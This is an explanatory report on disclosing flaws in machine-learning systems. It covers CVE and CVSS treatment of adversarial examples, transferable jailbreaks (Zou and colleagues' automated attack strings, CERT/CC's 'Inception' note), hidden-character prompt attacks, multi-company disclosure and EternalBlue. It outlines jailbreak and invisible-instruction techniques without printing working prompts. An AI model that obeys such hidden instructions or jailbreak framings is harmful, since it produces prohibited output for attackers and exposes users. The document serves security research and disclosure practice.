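But developers could follow the MD5 record's advice to stop using the algorithm, because newer fingerprint algorithms were available. In 2020 nobody could offer a secure substitute for gradient descent, so developers reading a record for it would learn that most of their neural networks had a flaw, but not what to use instead.

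### The argument for exactly one ID

Spring and colleagues checked the note against the CVE rules one at a time, as a CNA would. They used version 3.0 of the rules, which had taken effect two weeks before CERT/CC published the note. The CVE Program (2024) replaced version 3.0 after a 90-day transition, so the table also gives the nearest current rules.

| Question | 2020 rule | Current rule | Answer for the note |
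|---|---|---|---|
| Does the owner call it a vulnerability? | 7.1.1 | 4.1.1 | No clear owner |
| Does it violate a security policy? | 7.1.2 | 4.1 (definition) | Yes, if acceptable error rates are a policy |
| Does it have a negative impact? | 7.1.3 | 4.1 (definition), 4.1.2 | Very likely, in some products |
| Does it depend on another flaw? | 7.2.2 | 4.2.15 | No |
| Do the products share the vulnerable code? | 7.2.4 | 4.2.13 | Not necessarily, so the rule doesn't settle the matter |
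| Is there a secure way to use the design? | 7.2.5 | 4.2.14 | None known, so one ID |
| Is it within the CNA's scope? | 7.3.1, 7.3.2 | 4.2.16.1, 4.2.16.2 | Yes, for CERT/CC |
| Is it public? | 7.4.1, 7.4.2 | 4.2.4, 4.2.5 | Yes |
| Do customers control the product? | 7.4.4–7.4.6 | None | Yes |
| Is the product publicly available? | 7.4.7 | 4.2.10 | Yes |

Spring and colleagues first had to show that the flaw was a vulnerability. In 2020 a CNA had to accept the product owner's judgement on that question. MD5's owner is in effect the standards body that published its specification, but gradient descent has no such body. Spring and colleagues thought the closest match to a vendor, though a poor one, was the researchers who described its basic form for neural networks in the late 1980s. They didn't think the lack of a clear owner ruled out a vulnerability, since software that its makers have abandoned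 can still have vulnerabilities.

Spring and colleagues relied more on the idea of a security policy. A company that installs a classifier accepts some rate of error, and one could call that rate its policy. Suppose the company accepts mistakes on 1% of ordinary images. An attacker who can submit images that the classifier nearly always gets wrong has violated the policy, even though each mistake looks like an ordinary one. Spring and colleagues admit that security analysts may find such policies difficult to reason about, because they are used to rules that a program either breaks or doesn't.

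Rule 7.2.5, now 4.2.14, determines how many CVE IDs to assign. Unlike decimal arithmetic, gradient descent had no known secure way to be used, so the flaw was in the method itself and all the affected products had to share one ID. Spring and colleagues concluded that, under a literal reading of the rules, the note deserved an ID.

Their conclusion mostly holds under the new rules. The CVE Program kept the important provision almost word for word and added others that support the conclusion. CNAs should now assign an ID whether or not a fix exists (rule 4.2.7). If they can't clearly decide after a good-faith effort, they should err on the side of assigning one (rule 4.4.3), so that people can at least refer to the problem.

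The step from "no known secure method" to "one ID" is uncertain. Rule 4.2.14 is about using a design securely, and keeping attackers away from a classifier's inputs might count as secure use. For example, a factory that sorts its own bolts with a camera in a locked building may not be at risk from altered images. If a CNA counted that as secure use, each product that exposed its classifier to attackers would need its own ID. The same would be true if the CNA were unsure, because the rule then recommends separate IDs for all known vulnerable implementations. Spring and colleagues recognised that isolating an algorithm this way might be possible, but knew of no public discussion of how to do it.

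### The analysts' objections

When Spring and colleagues discussed the case with CERT/CC's analysts, several participants thought the flaw fit better in a general category, such as a CWE entry. They had three main objections.

One problem was that gradient descent has no owner. Ordinary disclosure relies on having somebody to notify and somebody to write the fix. The group considered whether patents could settle who owns an algorithm but didn't reach an answer. A specific model for a specific purpose can be patentable, while a general algorithm such as logistic regression is not. I don't think the rules require an owner, since a CNA that coordinates reports can assign an ID itself. But without an owner, no one would be responsible for updating the record or announcing a repair.

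Another objection was that products differ in how much they expose their models to attackers. Knowing that a developer trained a model with gradient descent isn't enough to show that anyone can exploit it. But the same is true of ordinary faulty libraries, which have CVE IDs even though some products that contain them never call the faulty function. The objection seems to work better as a warning about how people would use the ID than as a reason not to assign one.

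The analysts' remaining objection was that the flaw had no patch. Many organisations require their staff to repair every flaw with a CVE ID within a set time, but the only known remedy for this one was defence in depth, which means surrounding the model with other protections in case it fails. A team with a deadline would have to remove the system or get permission to accept the risk. Rule 4.2.7 resolves the objection as a matter of CVE procedure, but it doesn't solve the team's problem.

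An ID might also have had little effect. Companies rarely reveal which algorithms or models their products use, and some might refuse to, calling the choice a trade secret, so a scanner would have had nothing to look up. Spring and colleagues thought the ID might exist without anyone ever finding it on a real system. In a better outcome, owners would discover they had more vulnerable systems than they had thought, and reconsider whether they needed them or had protected them well enough.

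The category the analysts preferred already existed as CWE-1039, and either a training algorithm or a particular model could be an example of it. Being an example of a CWE entry doesn't rule out a CVE ID. In the current rules, the MD5 record is an instance of CWE-328, which covers weak fingerprint algorithms, and gradient descent could likewise be an instance of CWE-1039.

Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation. They found that the rules supported assigning an ID but that at least some professionals did not, and they were unsure whether the rules or the professionals' views should change.

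### A severity score of 10.0

CVE records usually come with a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CERT/CC's note displays a score of 0, but only because all the fields are blank. Spring and colleagues tried to fill them in, using version 3.1 of the system. CVSS asks for the reasonable worst case, and they chose these values:

| Metric | Choice | Reason | Weight |
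|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | An attacker may be able to force the error remotely | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low | Software can automate the attack | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None | The attacker need not log in | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None | The victim need not do anything | 0.85 |
| Scope | Changed | A fooled model can affect the car or robot around it | Changes the formula |
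| Confidentiality | None | They left this aside | 0 |
| Integrity | High | The model gives a false answer | 0.56 |
| Availability | High | A misled car could crash | 0.56 |

The ease of exploitation comes from the first four weights:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The impact takes two steps. The last three weights combine into 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 0.56)(1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.806. Since the scope has changed, the impact is then

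7.52 × (0.806 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.806 − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 5.76

The final score is 1.08 × (3.89 + 5.76) ≈ 10.42, which CVSS caps at 10.0, the highest possible score.

Spring and colleagues thought this was probably unreasonable, or at least out of step with the scores for other flaws. People can use an algorithm for almost anything, so it is hard to define a reasonable worst case. For an application that sorts holiday photos, one might leave the scope unchanged and set integrity to low and availability to none, which would give the same flaw a score of 5.3.

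The 10.0 also appears to combine different attacks. The network rating is for an attacker who sends the model an input remotely, but the car crash in the example would be caused by stickers on a road. If an analyst gave the sticker attack a physical vector, with a weight of 0.2, and changed nothing else, the score would fall to 7.3. That vector might not be right either, since the attacker touches the road and not the car.

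People had already complained that CVSS suited industrial control systems, medical devices and robots badly, so Spring and colleagues suspected that the scoring system was at fault. They preferred an alternative that some of them had helped to design, in which each organisation's priorities depend on its own circumstances. That seems sensible here, because the severity of this flaw depends almost entirely on the product around the model, and a single score for gradient descent would be the same for a hospital as for a photo-sharing site.

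### An ID for a T-shirt attack

Spring and colleagues then considered giving IDs to particular trained models, using an imaginary record they named "CVE-tee" as an example. Other researchers had designed a T-shirt pattern that kept two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, from detecting the person wearing it. Both had been trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled images. The researchers hadn't published their code or said exactly which copies of the models they used, but Spring and colleagues thought the paper was detailed enough to identify at least two downloadable models that the shirt would work against.

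A real case of this kind may already have occurred. CVE-2019-8760 covers a flaw in Apple's Face ID software that the company fixed by improving the machine-learning models. Apple released no details of its response, so Spring and colleagues used the T-shirt example instead.

The main advantage of a model-level ID is that it identifies something a security team could look for, since a trained model has a version and is easier to list in an inventory than an algorithm. The advice can also be more specific. For gradient descent in general, CERT/CC could recommend only better training and other layers of protection. A company that uses one of these detectors to notice intruders could require everyone on site to wear a uniform, or switch to infrared cameras and a model trained on infrared images. To fool the infrared model, an attacker would need a shirt with a deceptive heat pattern, which is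 harder to make than a printed one.

The flaw's boundaries are harder to define, however. Spring and colleagues use one ID for both detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, but rule 4.2.13 favours separate IDs unless the products clearly share vulnerable code. The two detectors share training data, and it is unclear whether that should count. Developers have also rebuilt Faster R-CNN many times since 2015 in several frameworks, and others have adapted those versions. Somebody would have to decide which versions were similar enough to share an ID. Spring and colleagues leave open whether the ID might belong to the training data or the framework instead.

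There would also be many more IDs, because one algorithm can produce any number of models. Spring and colleagues still expected no more than several hundred a year, compared with about 20,000 CVE IDs for all products in 2019. That estimate may be too low now, but the workload would depend less on the number of records than on their scores. Worst-case scoring would rate most of them critical (above 9.0), and a team can't give priority to everything. Researchers might also see a CVE ID as a mark against their work and stop sharing trained models, particularly if nobody could tell them how to remove the flaw.

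Under the current rule 4.1.4, the CVE Program advises CNAs not to count physical attacks as vulnerabilities unless the product has a specific feature, claim or policy that defends against them. The examples under that rule concern locked devices, theft and access to hardware components, so a CNA could reasonably decide that the rule doesn't apply to a T-shirt. If it does apply, a camera advertised as able to detect intruders in any clothing would be more likely to get a CVE record than one sold without such a claim.

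I think a model-level ID would be more useful than one for gradient descent, but only if the model is widely available and the record describes a particular attack. Some altered image would fool almost any detector, so a record that said only this about YOLOv2 would not help anyone choose between detectors. NVIDIA has since argued that IDs should be assigned to the applications and frameworks around models, not to the models themselves.

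### Defences then and now

In 2020, CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. Besides defence in depth, it recommended adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model during training and teach it the correct answers to the altered inputs. Formally, they minimise the loss under the worst change δ that is no larger than some limit ε:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*f*(θ, *x* + δ), *y*) ]

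With a limit of 0.03, the worst change lowers the faded stop sign's score from 0.1 to −0.05. Training therefore counts the sign as misclassified, even though the classifier gets the unaltered version right, and adjusts the weights to widen the margin. CERT/CC considered this kind of training the only well-tested defence for models that must accept hostile inputs. It makes attacks significantly harder but doesn't guarantee that they will fail. Other proposals, such as cleaning up the input first or hiding the gradient, failed once the attacker knew about them.

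Even perfect protection against small changes would leave systems open to larger ones. Researchers often study small changes because they are easier to analyse mathematically, but Spring and colleagues point out that real attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. Someone with permission to alter a file can usually alter all of it. The T-shirt covers much of a person's body, so a defence against barely visible changes might not stop it.

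UK AISI's universal jailbreaks of 2025, and the prompt injections that still worked on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 in 2026, suggest that language models still have no general defence. Developers train these models by gradient descent too. Attacks now succeed less often, so defences are clearly improving. These results are only indirect evidence about image classifiers, where attackers can adjust each input by tiny amounts, and tests of one kind of system may not apply to the other.

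A secure way to train models would also reverse the argument for a single ID, because rule 4.2.14 would then require a separate ID for each known product that failed to use it. Those records would be much more like ordinary CVE records, since each would have a supplier to notify and a fix to wait for.

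## One attack on many companies' models: transferable jailbreaks

An attack developed on one model often works on others, even when their developers keep the weights and training data secret. Researchers call this transfer and have known about it in image classifiers since at least 2014. It complicates disclosure because someone who finds a jailbreak for one chatbot may have found one that also works on competitors' chatbots. The companies share no code, so a fix by one does not protect the others' customers.

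### An attack found on open models

People had found most of the jailbreaks known in early 2023 by trying different wordings by hand. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the search. Their program looked for a string of text that, when attached to a prohibited request, made a model likely to comply. The search needs full access to a model, so they ran it on open models, using two sizes of Vicuna and, in one run, Guanaco as well. They then tried the strings on commercial models that they could only query.

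The test used 388 harmful requests that were not used in the search. An attack counted as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply, which sometimes required human judgement. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the attack succeeded.

| Model | Request alone | String found on Vicuna | String found on Vicuna and Guanaco | At least one of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
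| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 34.3 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The last column is the most relevant to a real attacker, who can keep trying. The figures for Google's PaLM 2 are not quite comparable with the others, because Zou and colleagues generated eight answers to each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any was harmful. Claude 2 looks much safer than the rest, but Anthropic's chat interface seems to have filtered some requests before they reached the model. The researchers got a harmful answer from Claude 2 as well, after some manual preparation of the conversation.

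Before publication, the researchers shared their results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They then released the paper and code without the complete strings or the most dangerous parts of the models' answers. They thought the technique was simple enough for any dedicated team to discover, and that handwritten jailbreaks were already so common that another method would do little harm for the time being. They don't mention telling anyone else, although the attack also worked on open models from other developers, such as Falcon and Pythia.

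Zou and colleagues expected their example strings to stop working, since the companies now knew about them, but anyone with the published code could search for new strings that the companies had not blocked. The researchers were unsure whether the underlying problem could be solved. The companies have since replaced all five models, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest. The attack remains a standard reference. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, cites it as its example of a flaw that affects many systems at once.

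### Why attacks transfer

The faded stop sign from the discussion of gradient descent shows how two models can share a weakness without sharing any code. The sign had redness 0.6 and roundness 0.3, and a classifier with the score 3*x*₁ − 4*x*₂ − 0.5 recognised it until an attacker changed the features to 0.582 and 0.324. Suppose a second company trains its own classifier on its own photographs and arrives at

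*s* = 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ − 0.25

This classifier gives the original sign a score of 0.05 and the altered one about −0.06, so the attack also works on a model the attacker never saw. A third company's classifier relies mostly on redness, with the score 4*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2.5. Its score falls only from 0.2 to about 0.15, so it still recognises the sign. In general, the attack transfers better the more closely the models' gradients point in the same direction.

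Separately trained models may have similar gradients because they learn from similar data. Zou and colleagues cite a 2019 theory that classifiers learn patterns that do predict the right answer but that small changes easily disturb. Well-trained models would learn many of the same patterns whatever their design. Earlier work had derived conditions on the data under which attacks transfer between linear models, and found some experimental support for them in other models. Language models all learn from large amounts of web text, so the theory could apply to them too. The attack's success against Google's and Anthropic's models fits the theory, since those companies probably trained their models quite differently from Vicuna, but this is weak evidence because outsiders cannot compare the training data.

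Another possible reason is imitation. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which makes it in some sense a copy of GPT-3.5, and researchers on image classifiers had already found that attacks transfer especially well between a model and its copy. This would explain why GPT-3.5 was the most vulnerable model in the table, but not why the attack worked on two thirds of the requests to PaLM 2, or why adding Guanaco to the search raised the success rate against Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%. Zou and colleagues also found that strings developed on models trained on Claude's answers did best on average against the commercial models. The average doesn't show whether the advantage was mainly against Claude, as it would be if imitation were the reason. They suggested making similar copies of several commercial models and checking whether each copy yields better attacks on its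 original.

Attacks may also transfer because the models are all supposed to follow instructions. Some of the strings looked like nonsense, but others contained English phrases that resembled a request to comply, which any capable model might understand. Zou and colleagues offer this only as an anecdotal observation. The explanation seems to fit handwritten jailbreaks better, since they usually consist of ordinary sentences.

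How a finder works out whom to warn depends on why the jailbreak transfers. If imitation matters most, the finder could trace which models were trained to imitate which others. If the cause is shared data or a shared ability to follow instructions, almost any language model might have the flaw, and the finder has to test them one by one.

Running the search for longer kept making the strings more effective against the open models, but after a certain point they transferred less well to the commercial ones. Presumably the later steps exploited peculiarities of Vicuna and Guanaco that other models didn't have.

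### Eight services and one reply

In 2025 CERT/CC tried to coordinate the disclosure of two jailbreaks across most of the large chatbot companies. It published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211) on 25 April. David Kuszmar had reported one jailbreak, which he called "Inception", that used nested fictional scenarios. Jacob Liddle had reported the other, which began by asking a model how it should not answer.

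Inception worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's models. Liddle's jailbreak worked on all of these except Meta AI. Each jailbreak used nearly identical wording on every service it affected, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a systemic weakness. CERT/CC considered each jailbreak low in severity by itself, but thought the number of affected services increased the risk.

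| Company | Date CERT/CC told it | Days before publication | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Anthropic | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Google | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |

Microsoft doesn't appear among the notified companies, even though CERT/CC named Copilot as affected.

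DeepSeek thanked the reporter but said that the model had invented the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in his example, so no real information had leaked. It considered the problem a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving its protections. DeepSeek did not deny in its statement that the jailbreak worked. CERT/CC then recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by Inception, but still named it among the affected services in the description.

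In the machine-readable version of CERT/CC's note, DeepSeek is the only company with a recorded status, and it is listed as not affected. A security tool that relied on this field would therefore find no affected products. The CVE ID field is also empty.

CERT/CC also writes in the note that various affected vendors provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the table. Some companies may have made changes without giving a statement for publication, but readers cannot tell which ones, or when. CERT/CC does not give model versions or say how often the attacks worked.

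Companies have not always been silent in such cases. Three months earlier, CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) covered a jailbreak of a single company's model, reported by Kuszmar. CERT/CC's record of that report includes a reply, apparently from OpenAI, thanking him and saying the company was constantly working to make its models more robust. Cullen wrote up both this case and VU#667211. Companies may be less likely to reply when a report covers many of them because none feels singled out, but two cases are too few to establish this.

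### Invisible characters

An earlier disclosure to several companies at once had also drawn little response. In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues attacked text-processing systems by changing how the text was stored without visibly changing it on the screen. For example, a reader would see an instruction to send money to account 1234, but the French translation said 4321. A filter for abusive comments rated one insult 96.8% toxic and an identical-looking version 8.2% toxic. They tested open models and commercial services from Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, and found that every system was vulnerable to at least three variants of the attack.

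Unlike most adversarial attacks, these have fairly straightforward defences. A service can remove or convert the troublesome characters before the model receives the text, much as ordinary software cleans up user input. This doesn't require retraining the model or finding a substitute for gradient descent. It isn't entirely simple, though, because some applications need those characters, for instance to mix Arabic and English.

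The same group had used related tricks to make a program's source code look harmless to a human reviewer while it did something else when run. They reported the source-code attack to nineteen suppliers of programming tools, and the attack on language systems to four suppliers. Most of the toolmakers acted, though some needed prodding. According to the group's account on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Google was the only language company that had acted by the time the researchers gave a talk on the subject in 2022. They later heard that Microsoft was working on a fix. *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024) reports that the coordinated disclosure of the source-code attack took 99 days and led to patches for dozens of tools.

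The comparison is unusually informative because the same people reported similar attacks. They suggested that data scientists have a different culture from programmers, that large models take longer to rebuild and test, and that the press was less interested in attacks on machine learning. The second reason seems weak for a flaw that a company can fix outside the model. The companies may also have thought a bad translation was less serious than a hidden back door in software.

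Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* and found that 36% had no channel for disclosing vulnerabilities. Only 18% mentioned AI security in their policies. Among policies that dealt with particular kinds of attack, 71% included prompt injection in their scope and 27% included jailbreaking. Someone who reports a jailbreak to eight companies can therefore expect several of them to treat it as out of scope.

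### Transfer in newer models

Hidden-character attacks still work on some systems newer than those Boucher and colleagues tested. According to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), security researchers have documented since 2024 that several leading models read and obey instructions written in characters that people cannot see. Cyber Security News reports that the security company FireTail tested six services in 2025 and found that Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude seemed to remove the characters. FireTail reported the problem to Google on 18 September, and published its findings after Google said it would take no action.

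An attack can also stay useful because new companies enter the market. Shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model, experts noticed that it was vulnerable to jailbreaks that other developers had long since patched, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT, DeepSeek Vulnerable to AI Jailbreaks*. Those developers' fixes had protected only their own users. Palo Alto Networks tested finished consumer products, expecting them to have stronger protections than the underlying models, and found that all of them could still be jailbroken in some way.

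These results suggest that general methods of attack transfer widely, but they don't show how reliably a particular text does. Palo Alto Networks, for example, may have needed different wording for each product. Gray Swan's success rates don't show whether the prompt injections that worked on GPT-6 Astra also worked on Claude Opus 5. The best recent evidence that a single text can work on almost all models is still CERT/CC's note, but it concerns models from early 2025, and developers have improved their defences since then. It would be unwise to assume that a new jailbreak works on all current models, or on only one.

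### How many IDs?

How the CVE rules treat a transferable jailbreak depends on what the affected products have in common. This matters only if a CNA accepts the attack as a vulnerability, which the rule on imperfect detection may prevent.

| Situation | IDs | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Separately trained models that share neither code nor weights | One for each model | Each developer |
| An open-weight model with fifty fine-tuned derivatives | One if the weights count as shared code, up to 51 if this is unclear | The original developer and the maintainer of every derivative |
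| An application built on another company's model | One for the model, and another for the application if it uses the model insecurely | The model's developer, and sometimes the application's |

Rule 4.2.13 recommends a separate ID for each product when the models were trained separately, since they don't share vulnerable code. FireTail's results support this, because some companies had evidently dealt with the hidden characters while others had not. Each company can fix its own product without waiting for others. There is also a known secure way to handle text with hidden characters, so rule 4.2.14 would require an ID for every product that fails to use it.

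Inception would get up to eight IDs on this reading, and Liddle's jailbreak up to seven more. If a CNA couldn't decide whether the two jailbreaks were independently fixable, it should give each company a single ID for both, for a total of up to eight. Separate records for each company would be more useful than one shared record, because each company can at least block a particular jailbreak, and its record could give the date of that fix. Someone could still argue that all the models inherit the weakness from a common training method and should share one ID, as with gradient descent.

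Open-weight models make it harder to decide how many vulnerability records a jailbreak should get. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, and fifty other groups fine-tune copies, for instance to answer medical questions or write in Finnish. If someone then finds a jailbreak that works on the original and all the copies, the closest comparison is a flaw in a software library that many programs use, which would mean one record covering all 51 models.

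The comparison may not hold, though, because weights aren't code in the usual sense and fine-tuning changes them. After heavy fine-tuning, a derivative may have few weights identical to the original's, which could leave a CNA unsure and lead it to assign 51 IDs. A derivative might also have a flaw of its own. If the original model refuses a request and the derivative complies because fine-tuning weakened its refusals, the ID should be assigned to the derivative.

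Makers of other products can often switch to a new version of a software library with few changes, but when a developer releases a better version of an open-weight model, the fifty derivatives stay as they were. The developer may not know who made them. Each group has to repeat its fine-tuning on the new version, check that the result still does its job, and persuade users to download it. Groups that can't do this might put a filter in front of the old model, and some will have abandoned theirs.

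A shared CVE record could warn users of all fifty derivatives before anyone has tested them. Under the CVE rules, a record can list a product as "unknown", meaning that it could be affected, and the CNA should then determine whether it is within a reasonable time. Listing the derivatives as "unknown" seems better than assuming that they all inherit the flaw, since fine-tuning might have accidentally removed it from some.

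In the remaining situation, a company builds a customer-service assistant on a model that runs on another company's servers. If a jailbreak exploits a flaw in the model, the model's developer should get the ID and fix the flaw, and the assistant's maker can cite that ID in its own advisory. The CVE Program's 2024 rules require a supplier that is a CNA to report such a flaw to the company it depends on. If that company is also a CNA, the supplier must let it decide first whether to assign an ID.

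The assistant gets its own ID if it does something insecure with a model that others use safely, such as issuing refunds without anyone's approval. Inception may have affected an application built on another company's model. Microsoft has built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so Copilot and ChatGPT might have needed only one ID between them.

### Coordinating several companies

Multi-party coordinated disclosure extends the ordinary procedure to several companies. The finder, or a coordinator such as CERT/CC, has to work out which companies are affected. They all then observe the same embargo, a period during which nobody publishes, and release their advisories together. CNAs that know about the flaw should cooperate on assigning IDs so that the flaw gets only one.

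Reporting a flaw to every affected company takes a lot of work. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Talking Trojan* (2022) describes how different suppliers wanted reports through their own web forms, a bug-bounty company, email, or an encrypted mailing list. Many open-source projects had no way to receive a report under embargo. The researchers also found that bug bounties, which pay finders for reports, could conflict with coordination between companies. For instance, a finder might lose the payment if the program's terms forbid sharing the report with competitors. Longpre and colleagues found that companies don't pass reports of AI flaws on to other affected companies by default, so the finder usually has to contact each one.

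The embargo protects the slower companies. If one company publishes early, attackers learn of a flaw that the others haven't fixed. In ordinary software, a patch alone can reveal the flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program. Companies that host their own models are less exposed to this. If OpenAI changed ChatGPT on Monday and Google changed Gemini on Friday, outsiders would have little to compare.

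Publishing the text of a jailbreak can do more immediate harm than publishing a software flaw. An attacker usually has to adapt a software attack to each product, but the Inception jailbreak worked on eight services with nearly the same wording. CERT/CC told X about it on 8 April, so if another company had published the details at the end of March, users of Grok would have been exposed before X received the report. For open-weight models the exposure could be permanent, because the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

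### Whom to tell

The case for telling every affected company is that only that company can protect its users. An attacker who has a jailbreak for one chatbot can try it on the others within minutes, so leaving a company out doesn't keep its product safe for long. Other people may also find the same attack. *Fall of Giants* (2021) described using invisible characters to attack commercial text services two months before Boucher and colleagues released their own attack. Criminals had already used such characters in 2018 to get phishing links past Microsoft's filters, so Boucher and colleagues would have achieved little by keeping their work secret.

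Telling fewer people reduces the risk of a leak. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak is about 8% with eight recipients and about 39% with fifty. The risk is worth taking if the recipients will fix their products, but the record so far is poor. Six of the seven companies that CERT/CC contacted provided no statement, and three of the four that Boucher and colleagues told had made no changes by the time of their talk. Competitors might also use a report to embarrass each other or test each other's products.

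How widely to share a report should probably depend on what the attack can achieve. Inception was of low severity by itself, and at least eight services needed to know about it, so telling all of them seems clearly right. X and Meta should have heard as early as the others, and Microsoft should have been on the list. But a universal jailbreak that produces serious help with biological weapons is most dangerous in the few models that have the relevant knowledge, so the finder could tell their developers first and wait for fixes before telling anyone else.

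A private warning to the maintainers of all fifty derivatives, some of them hobbyists, is unlikely to stay private, and warning only the original developer leaves the derivatives unprotected. The developer could prepare a repaired model and a filter under embargo, then publish both with the warning. The derivatives would still be exposed for a while, but their maintainers would have something to install.

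## Flaws kept for attack: EternalBlue, and attacks on models that are not reported

Reporting a jailbreak to eight companies makes sense if the finder wants it fixed, but intelligence agencies, police forces and criminals often want a flaw to stay open so they can keep using it. Spring and colleagues give this as the last of their three reasons why a flaw may have no CVE record. The best-known case is a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency (NSA) kept for its own use.

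### EternalBlue

The flaw was in the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. The NSA wrote an exploit for it (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) called EternalBlue. It let an attacker run software on an unpatched computer he could reach over the network, without a password or any action by the user. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years, and that staff had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to withhold from Microsoft.

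In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had stolen NSA hacking tools. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft about the flaw now known as CVE-2017-0144, and Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017 without saying who had reported the flaw. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, the NSA's exploit for it.

WannaCry followed on 12 May. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, and it spread using EternalBlue. It encrypted the files on each computer and demanded a ransom. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, and hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea. In June another destructive program, NotPetya, used the same exploit.

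Slow patching and the NSA's secrecy both left computers open to WannaCry. Most victims ran Windows 7, for which Microsoft had released the patch 59 days before the attack. If the NSA had reported the flaw when it first began using it, the patch would have been about five years old by the time of the attack, and far fewer computers would have lacked it.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which flaws to keep. "Equities" means the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. The process dates from 2010, and the White House published a charter for it in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. The government has not said whether the EternalBlue flaw went through the process.

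Agencies should submit newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known, and a review board then considers them. The board has members from the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, and from the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Office of Management and Budget. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, acts as the board's secretariat.

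Under the charter, the board considers how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and whether users would install a patch. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, policing and military operations. It also considers how companies and other countries would react if they learned that the government had known about the flaw. If members can't agree, they vote, and an agency that objects to the result can take the matter to the National Security Council. The board reviews the flaws it keeps every year. It can also choose a middle course between secrecy and disclosure, such as telling certain organisations how to protect themselves without describing the flaw.

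The exceptions could be large. An agreement with a foreign government or private company may prevent disclosure, so an agency that buys an exploit under a confidentiality clause may have nothing it can submit. In 2016, for example, the FBI paid an outside party to unlock a terrorist's iPhone, then said it could not put the method through the process because it had not bought the technical details.

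The US government has published few figures. The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its review, but did not say how long it had used them first. An official report for 2023, which became public in early 2025, included the first annual count of disclosed flaws, which was 39. Ten of these had been through the process in an earlier year, so the government had presumably kept them for a time. The report did not include the number of flaws the government still held.

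*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) explains that companies in China must report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days. Researchers there must not publish details before a fix exists, or share them with foreign organisations other than the product's supplier. The ministry therefore learns of many flaws before the public does, without having to find or buy them.

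### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

Governments keep flaws secret because they are useful for spying, investigations and military operations, and because a rival government is unlikely to disclose the flaws it knows about in return. The usual objection is that other people will find the same flaw. If they do, the government has left its own citizens exposed to an attack it could have prevented. This objection is stronger the more often other people rediscover flaws.

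Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, had unusually good data on this question because a private group of exploit developers, which they call BUSBY, gave them information on more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Over half of the underlying flaws were still publicly unknown in March 2016. They checked which of the others had become public, and when. In the median year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the stock. The figure was below 1% over 90 days, and 40% when they treated all 14 years as one period.

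Ablon and Bogart concluded that private and public discovery overlapped little. This could mean that flaws are very hard to find, or that software contains so many that two searchers seldom find the same one. Either explanation would favour keeping a flaw, because disclosing it would protect people only a little. If flaws are hard to find, an adversary probably won't find that one, and if there are many, he can find another. Ablon and Bogart also give the opposing argument that even a small chance of rediscovery may justify disclosure if the consequences could be severe.

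In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used public and company records instead. They collected 2,679 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL. They included only flaws of high or critical severity, except for OpenSSL, where they also included medium severity. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two different parties had reported it, usually before a patch came out. They found 340 such flaws, or 12.7% of the total. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, but only 3.5% for OpenSSL, whose records often omitted second finders.

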